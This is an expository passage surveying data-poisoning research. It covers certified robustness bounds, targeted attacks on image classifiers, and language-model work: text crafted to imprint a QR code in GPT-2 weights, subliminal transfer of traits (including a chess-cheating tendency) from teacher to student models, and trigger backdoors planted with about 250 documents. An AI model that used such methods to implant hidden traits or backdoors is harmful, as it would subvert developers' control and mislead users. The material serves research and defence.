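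| Data set | Training labels | Lower bound on r | Upper bound on r | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0s and 4s | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Letters D and O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 55% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 99% |
| Loans | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |

The bounds are far apart, and the lower bound is often zero. On the census data it was zero for about 85% of test inputs, though it exceeded 500 for 5% of them.

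Even an exact r can be lower or higher than the number of changes needed against a particular learner. It can be too low because several linear classifiers may fit the data after r changes, and the victim may pick one that still labels the input correctly. This may be why so few attacks on the digits worked. It can be too high because r counts every label that the classifier fails to fit, including labels that a real attacker could leave alone. For example, two identical inputs with opposite labels always add at least one to r. On the film reviews, an earlier method that knows the victim's learner changed only 67 labels on average, and 61% of its attacks worked.

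A lower bound on r can still help guarantee that a prediction is correct. Suppose the correct rule is linear and an attacker has corrupted at most b training examples. The correct rule then makes at most b mistakes on the corrupted data, so if every linear classifier with at most b mistakes gives an input the same label, that label must be correct. A prediction is therefore correct if r for the opposite label exceeds b. Balcan, Blum and Hanneke (2022) introduced guarantees of this kind in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* and gave polynomial-time algorithms for linear classifiers under certain input distributions.

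The guarantee is empty for very flexible classifiers, because two of them can fit all the training data and still disagree about a new input. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, therefore consider only classifiers below a chosen complexity. For inputs on a line, complexity can be the number of times the label alternates. Their general method solves a new optimisation problem for each test input, although they find faster algorithms for some cases.

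### Predicting which images are vulnerable

For deep networks, an exhaustive search over targets is out of reach. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* instead tests three measures of vulnerability that a defender can compute without running an attack:

- **Consistency** is the share of correct predictions for an image during clean training. For CIFAR-10, the paper averages over 100 training runs of 40 passes each.
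- **Poisoning distance** is the size of the smallest single gradient step that makes the clean model give the image a chosen wrong label. The step lowers the loss for that label, and a binary search finds the size.
- **The budget bound** is the minimum poison ratio from Lu and colleagues, calculated for the model that this step produces.

Measuring consistency takes many training runs. Computing the distances requires only a trained model, and the budget bounds also require the clean data. For one image and all nine wrong labels, the distances take about a second to compute and the budget bounds take about 30 seconds.

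The budget bound applies to only one of the models that make the mistake, so an attacker might cause the same misclassification with a smaller budget by aiming for another. In the main experiments, the average bounds were between 0.04% and 0.34%, well below the 1% of training images that the attacker could alter, so they cannot explain why attacks failed. They may still indicate which attacks are harder.

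The attacks add barely visible noise to training images and leave their labels unchanged. Gradient matching makes the poisoned images' gradients resemble the gradient that would produce the wrong prediction. Feature collision places poisoned images close to the image the attacker wants misclassified in feature space, and bullseye polytope places them around it. In a first test on 100 aeroplane images from CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded in 79% of trials on average. It succeeded in every trial for 59% of the pairs of image and wrong label, but in fewer than 40% of trials for 17% of them.

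The next table compares success rates for the images with the highest and lowest consistency. "New last layer" means the victim trained only the last layer of an existing network.

| Attack and model | Most consistent images | Least consistent images |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 aeroplanes, ResNet-18 | 47% | 94% |
| Feature collision, CIFAR-10, new last layer | 1% | 28% |
| Bullseye polytope, CIFAR-10, new last layer | 50% | 95% |
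| Gradient matching, TinyImageNet, VGG-16 | 66% | 25% |

Some inconsistent images are easy targets only because the clean model often misclassifies them. The experiments with a new last layer used only images that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training, and inconsistent images were still easier to attack. The model's final confidence could not replace consistency as a predictor of how easy an image is to attack. In one comparison, images with 99.99% confidence but lower consistency were almost twice as easy to attack as highly consistent images with 99.85% confidence.

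Consistency predicts attack success much less well for ordinary images than for the extremes. Across 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, its correlation with success was −0.144 for gradient matching and −0.511 for bullseye polytope, so it accounts for about 2% and 26% of the variation. On TinyImageNet, the ordering reversed for some attacks. The paper attributes this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images.

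Consistency also doesn't depend on which wrong label the attacker wants. To test the other two measures, the paper compared the hardest and easiest wrong labels for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each measure ranked the two labels correctly for eight classes. Distance failed for cats and horses, and the budget bound failed for dogs and horses. The averages for the two labels often differed little relative to the variation between images, so neither measure is reliable for a single image.

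On ten highly consistent images, which are difficult to attack, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased the success rate of gradient matching only from 64% to 73%.

### The best any learner can do

Learning theory replaces the particular learner with the best possible one. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, analyse the following game:

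1. The attacker chooses a distribution of labelled examples.
2. A training set and one test example are drawn from it at random.
3. The attacker sees both and replaces up to a share λ of the training set.
4. The learner trains on the result and predicts the test label.

The learner's excess error is its error rate minus that of the best classifier in some fixed class. The VC dimension d of the class affects how small a learner can keep this excess. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with ten weights and a bias, d is 11.

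Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that if some classifier in the class makes no errors on clean data, the best achievable error is proportional to dλ. Without that assumption, Chornomaz and colleagues find that the best achievable excess error is proportional to √(dλ), up to logarithmic factors. This is much larger for small shares. For example, if dλ is 0.01, its square root is 0.1. For every learner, there is a fixed distribution on which this excess keeps recurring as the training set grows, so more data does not remove it.

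A learner has to make random choices to achieve this rate. The simplest case is guessing a coin toss after seeing 10,000 earlier tosses. If the coin is fair, any learner is wrong half the time without poison. Suppose an attacker knows the toss to be guessed and can change 100 of the earlier ones. If the learner predicts the side that came up more often, the attacker can make it wrong about 98% of the time by giving the wrong side the majority, since the number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000.

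Suppose the learner instead picks 101 tosses at random and predicts their majority. On average, only about one of them is poisoned, and one toss seldom decides the vote, so the error falls to about 58%. A smaller sample reduces the effect of poisoning but makes it harder to tell which side a biased coin favours. With k tosses, poisoning adds an error of order λ√k and sampling adds one of order 1/√k. The two are equal at k = 1/λ, where both are of order √λ.

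No learner can do much better. As the coin's probability of heads rises past one half, the learner has to switch from guessing tails to guessing heads. If it switches abruptly, a little poison reverses the guess. If it switches gradually, it often guesses the less likely side of a biased coin.

For larger classes, Chornomaz and colleagues choose a classifier at random, with probability proportional to e^(−tL), where L is the share of training examples it misclassifies. Replacing a share λ of the data changes each L by at most λ, and therefore each classifier's probability by a factor of at most e^(2tλ). A moderate t favours accurate classifiers without letting a few examples determine the choice. Chornomaz and colleagues also show that the learner can use its random choices in a way that gives an attacker no advantage from seeing them in advance.

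### From the best learner to a particular one

The best possible guarantee scales as √(dλ), so cutting the poisoned share to a quarter halves the excess error. A bank with one learner and one data set can learn very little about its own risk from this rate. The proven upper bound, 36√(dλ) × ln(e/(dλ)), is below 100% only when dλ is less than about 0.0000043. For a linear classifier with ten weights and a bias, that limit is about four poisoned examples in ten million.

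The proven lower bound is √(dλ)/36, or 0.9 percentage points for the same classifier at 1% poison. It applies to a distribution chosen to be difficult, and the bank's data may be much easier. The bank's learner may also be much worse than the optimal one. Both bounds average over test inputs, so they cannot show whether the prediction for one applicant is at risk.

The bank needs a certificate for that prediction. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) defines a certificate as a number b such that no attack with budget b changes the prediction. Hanneke and colleagues call the largest such b the optimal certificate, and note that it can be impossible to compute because there may be infinitely many poisoned data sets to check. The method in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* can compute it for small linear models, but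 only for one random seed and one order of the data.

Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting method, gives a certificate with less computation. If ten models vote 7 to 3, and ties go to the current winner, an attacker has to change three votes. Each poisoned label affects only one model, so two flipped labels cannot change the outcome. This count assumes that one flip can change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* instead calculates how many flips each model can withstand. If every vote takes at least five flips to change, the attacker needs at least 15. For the median CIFAR-10 test image, ten very wide networks certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more flips than 1,000 networks certified by counting votes alone.

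## Language models: placing chosen properties in the weights through text

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up text. It takes the text so far and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss on the tokens that follow. GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million weights and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its last layer uses a matrix of about 38.6 million weights to turn 768 features into one score per token.

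An attacker who poisons text can only replace one token with another, whereas a pixel can be adjusted slightly in whatever direction helps. There is no known exact test for whether text can make a realistic training run produce a given set of weights. Most of the evidence therefore consists of witnesses, meaning sets of text that produced a chosen property.

Suppose an idealised learner always finds the lowest possible loss, and the attacker can supply unlimited text and generate all of it with the target model. Average cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so the target is a global minimum even though the loss is not convex. Any model with the same probabilities has the same loss, so the attacker can produce the behaviour of any target but not necessarily its exact weights. Real training starts from known weights and takes a limited number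 of steps on limited text, so this argument does not show which models it can produce.

### A QR code in the weight changes

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, trained one language model to write training text that gives another model a chosen property. The writer, a small Llama 3.2 model, rephrased Wikipedia articles, and in the main experiment GPT-2 trained on the rephrasings. They then computed a metagradient, as Engstrom and colleagues did for images, but with respect to how much each text counts in the loss. It shows whether counting a text slightly more would strengthen or weaken the property in the trained model.

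That number was the writer's reward for the text. Suppose the property is a higher value for one weight, and training is a single plain gradient step. A text whose gradient for that weight is −0.3 pushes the weight up and gets a positive reward, while a text with a gradient of 0.1 gets a negative one. When training takes many steps, the reward also includes the text's effect on how the model responds to later texts. Reinforcement learning made the writer more likely to produce highly rewarded text. GPT-2 was then reset to its original weights for the next round.

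Thrush and colleagues chose a QR code as the property. They recorded whether training raised or lowered each weight in a 21×21 corner of GPT-2's last-layer matrix. After 200 rounds, the writer's text made these 441 signs form a scannable code. GPT-2 had trained on this text for 96 steps, with 1,024 rephrasings per step, or 98,304 in total. The first rephrasing begins like an ordinary biography.

The corner connects 21 features to the first 21 tokens in the vocabulary, which are punctuation marks and digits. Text that does not contain those tokens can still change these weights, because the error for a token that does not come next equals its predicted probability, which is never zero.

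Thrush and colleagues ran the QR experiment only once and did not test the writer on new articles. They examined the method more closely with a 6×7 picture of the number 67, which has 42 signs, and tested this one on new articles. The only version to produce a perfect picture used the Adam optimiser and computed rewards through all 96 training steps. It narrowly missed on its first run and succeeded on a second with a different sample of articles. The picture was therefore reachable, and the first run had failed because of the search.

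The method failed to draw the picture when Thrush and colleagues replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, although they tried up to 14 step sizes. This is surprising because their theorem assumes plain gradient descent and a convex loss. Under those assumptions, rewarding texts one by one improves the writer in nearly the same direction as judging whole data sets would. The theorem does not establish that any particular property is attainable, and the picture may still be attainable with plain gradient descent despite the failed runs.

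In another experiment, the chosen property was a low loss on Spanish stories. A writer trained with plain gradient descent never learned to produce Spanish, but further training on its text still reduced a Llama model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Spanish from 204 to 54. Text from a writer trained with Adam reduced it to 31.

The writer's text sometimes looked unusual. With Adam, the Spanish goal produced stories in Spanish, and the goal of shrinking the last layer's weights produced gibberish. The rephrasings used to draw the 67 stayed mostly coherent.

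### How much of the model the text controls

The QR code fixes the direction of change for about one in 87,500 of the last layer's weights. The size of each change and every other weight in the model are unconstrained, so a vast set of models would count as success. QR codes also have error correction, so the code can still scan with some of the 441 signs wrong. The attacker in this experiment supplied all the text for the 96 steps and knew the starting weights and the training procedure. The experiment does not show what would happen if the training set also contained clean text.

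Some targets are provably out of reach in the same run. Adam divides each weight's recent average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, which limits how far one step can move the weight. At the settings Thrush and colleagues used, no text can move a weight by more than about 0.0006 in 96 steps, so a target that differs from GPT-2 by 0.001 in even one weight is unreachable.

With the rest of the procedure fixed, the text can produce only a tiny fraction of the remaining target weight vectors, because it holds too few bits to specify most of them. Each rephrasing had at most 128 tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000, or 17 bits per token, so the whole data set holds at most about 214 million bits. Specifying all of GPT-2's weights at 32-bit precision takes roughly 2 billion bits, even within the limits set by Adam. The count does not identify which weight vectors the text can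 produce, so it is not a certificate for any particular target. It also places no useful limit on a pattern of 441 signs, which takes only 441 bits to specify.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from text unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their best-known example, a "teacher" model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists comes to prefer owls too.

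The idealised learner helps explain why this is possible. The teacher has the lowest average loss on its own number lists, but so does every other model that would continue the lists in the same way, whatever animal it prefers. The student's starting weights, as well as the lists, therefore affect which of these models training approaches.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem about a student that starts from the same weights as the teacher. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, training on the teacher's outputs then moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher. With squared error, the argument is short. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared start by a small vector Δ, and let J be the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about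 JΔ. One gradient step of size η moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, and the inner product of this move with Δ is

η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

So a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step, Δ is a direction that lowers the trait's loss, and to a first approximation the student's step cannot raise that loss.

For example, let two linear models, a teacher and a student, start at weights (0, 0), and let the teacher move to (1, 2). On the input (3, −1), the teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 0. A step of size 0.1 moves the student to (0.3, −0.1). The student's second weight has moved away from the teacher's, but the student is slightly closer to the teacher overall, at a distance of 2.21 instead of 2.24.

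The theorem gives the direction in which the student moves but doesn't determine where it ends up. If JΔ is zero on the training inputs, the student does not move. The argument also requires the outputs to be nearly linear in the weights between the two models. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested this in ordinary and quantum neural networks. As the teacher moved further from the shared start, the student's performance first rose with the teacher's and then fell.

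*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the alignment lasts beyond one step. It repeats an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which the teacher learns to classify handwritten digits and also has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learns only to match those three outputs on images of random noise. Its accuracy on real digits averaged 55.3% over 100 random seeds, compared with about 10% for guessing.

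The student's gradient and the digit-classification gradient were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but positively aligned on 78% of steps. Kitkana and Arora then removed the aligned part of the student's gradient whenever the two were positively aligned. The student matched the three outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%.

### Properties transferred so far

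In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found that more complicated properties can also pass from a teacher model to a student model through unrelated data. The teacher and student came from the same base model in every experiment.

| Property | Before training | Student | Teacher | What the student learned from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% | Answers to unrelated instructions |
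| Predicting a random network's outputs (share of variance explained) | Almost no valid answers | 0.38 | 0.92 | Teacher's token probabilities on unrelated text |
| Attempting to cheat at chess | 10.9% | 58.3% | 100% | Teacher's token probabilities on number lists |

In a fourth experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. After training on number lists, the student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names.

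Each student acquired only part of its teacher's behaviour, and some received more than text. For the random network, the student needed the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. When it learned from text alone, its answers had the right format but explained none of the variance. An attacker who can only insert documents cannot supply those probabilities, so this experiment does not show that ordinary data poisoning can achieve the same result. The letter-counting experiment is closer to ordinary poisoning because its student learned from text alone.

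### Whether teacher and student must share a start

Dubiński and colleagues report that the original owl preference did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models need a shared starting point because both must connect the same biases to the same changes in output. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also calls a shared starting point a strict prerequisite in the digit experiment.

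Tang and colleagues found weaker transfer without it. They trained teachers to favour an animal, had them write number lists, and compared students trained on those lists with control students trained on an unmodified model's lists. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the favoured animal, and the median gain in those cases. Pythia and OLMo are families of small language models. Only the first row meets the theorem's condition, because models with the same random initialisation still diverge during pretraining.

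| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared start, but in these experiments a shared start made it much more frequent and much stronger. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often took so much training that the student became worse at modelling language.

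Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number occurs. When Tang and colleagues replaced a Pythia teacher's lists with random numbers that occurred at the same frequencies, the student still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. With OLMo models, it acquired only 5% to 36%. In preliminary experiments without a teacher, Long and Paulo (2026, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*) changed models' stated favourite animal by training them on uniformly random numbers and leaving selected numbers out of the loss. Someone who only contributes text could not use this method, because they cannot choose which tokens count towards the loss.

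Researchers have also disagreed about which training methods allow transfer. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for three models, and also reports no transfer with plain gradient descent. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which uses a stronger way of giving the teacher its bias, reports transfer when training all the weights and also with plain gradient descent, though the latter followed a longer search for suitable settings. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in a small Pythia model by training all the weights with plain gradient descent. Neither method therefore prevents transfer in general, and the failure of plain gradient descent to draw the 67 may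 not reflect a general limit either.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The attackers in these experiments controlled all the text in the final stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who controls only a tiny part of the text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text. The poisoned documents planted a simple backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise.

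The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which trained on over 20 times as much clean text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

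This is consistent with the threshold ratios for linear classifiers, which are high when training on the clean data strongly pushes the model away from the target. A model with a backdoor behaves normally on clean text, which almost never contains the trigger, so training on clean text does little to push the model away from the backdoor. The threshold ratio can therefore be close to zero.

A simplified learner shows why the number of poisoned documents can still matter. Suppose logistic regression has a separate weight for the trigger, starting at zero, and the clean data keep the score for "gibberish" at −3 when the trigger is absent. In one pass through the data, each poisoned document raises the trigger's weight by 0.02 times the error on that document. Clean documents don't change this weight because they lack the trigger. The score with the trigger is about −1.2 after 100 poisoned documents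 and about 0.5 after 250. It crosses zero, which flips the prediction, after about 200, whether there are a million clean documents or a billion.

If the attacker instead wanted the model to produce gibberish in response to ordinary text, every additional clean document would train the model away from that behavior, so the amount of poison would have to grow with the clean data.

In a real network, the trigger has no weight of its own, so clean text can gradually weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues observed this with another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, or whether more complex behaviours take more documents. They failed to plant the gibberish backdoor with 100 documents, but they tried only one kind of document, and another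 kind might work in smaller numbers.
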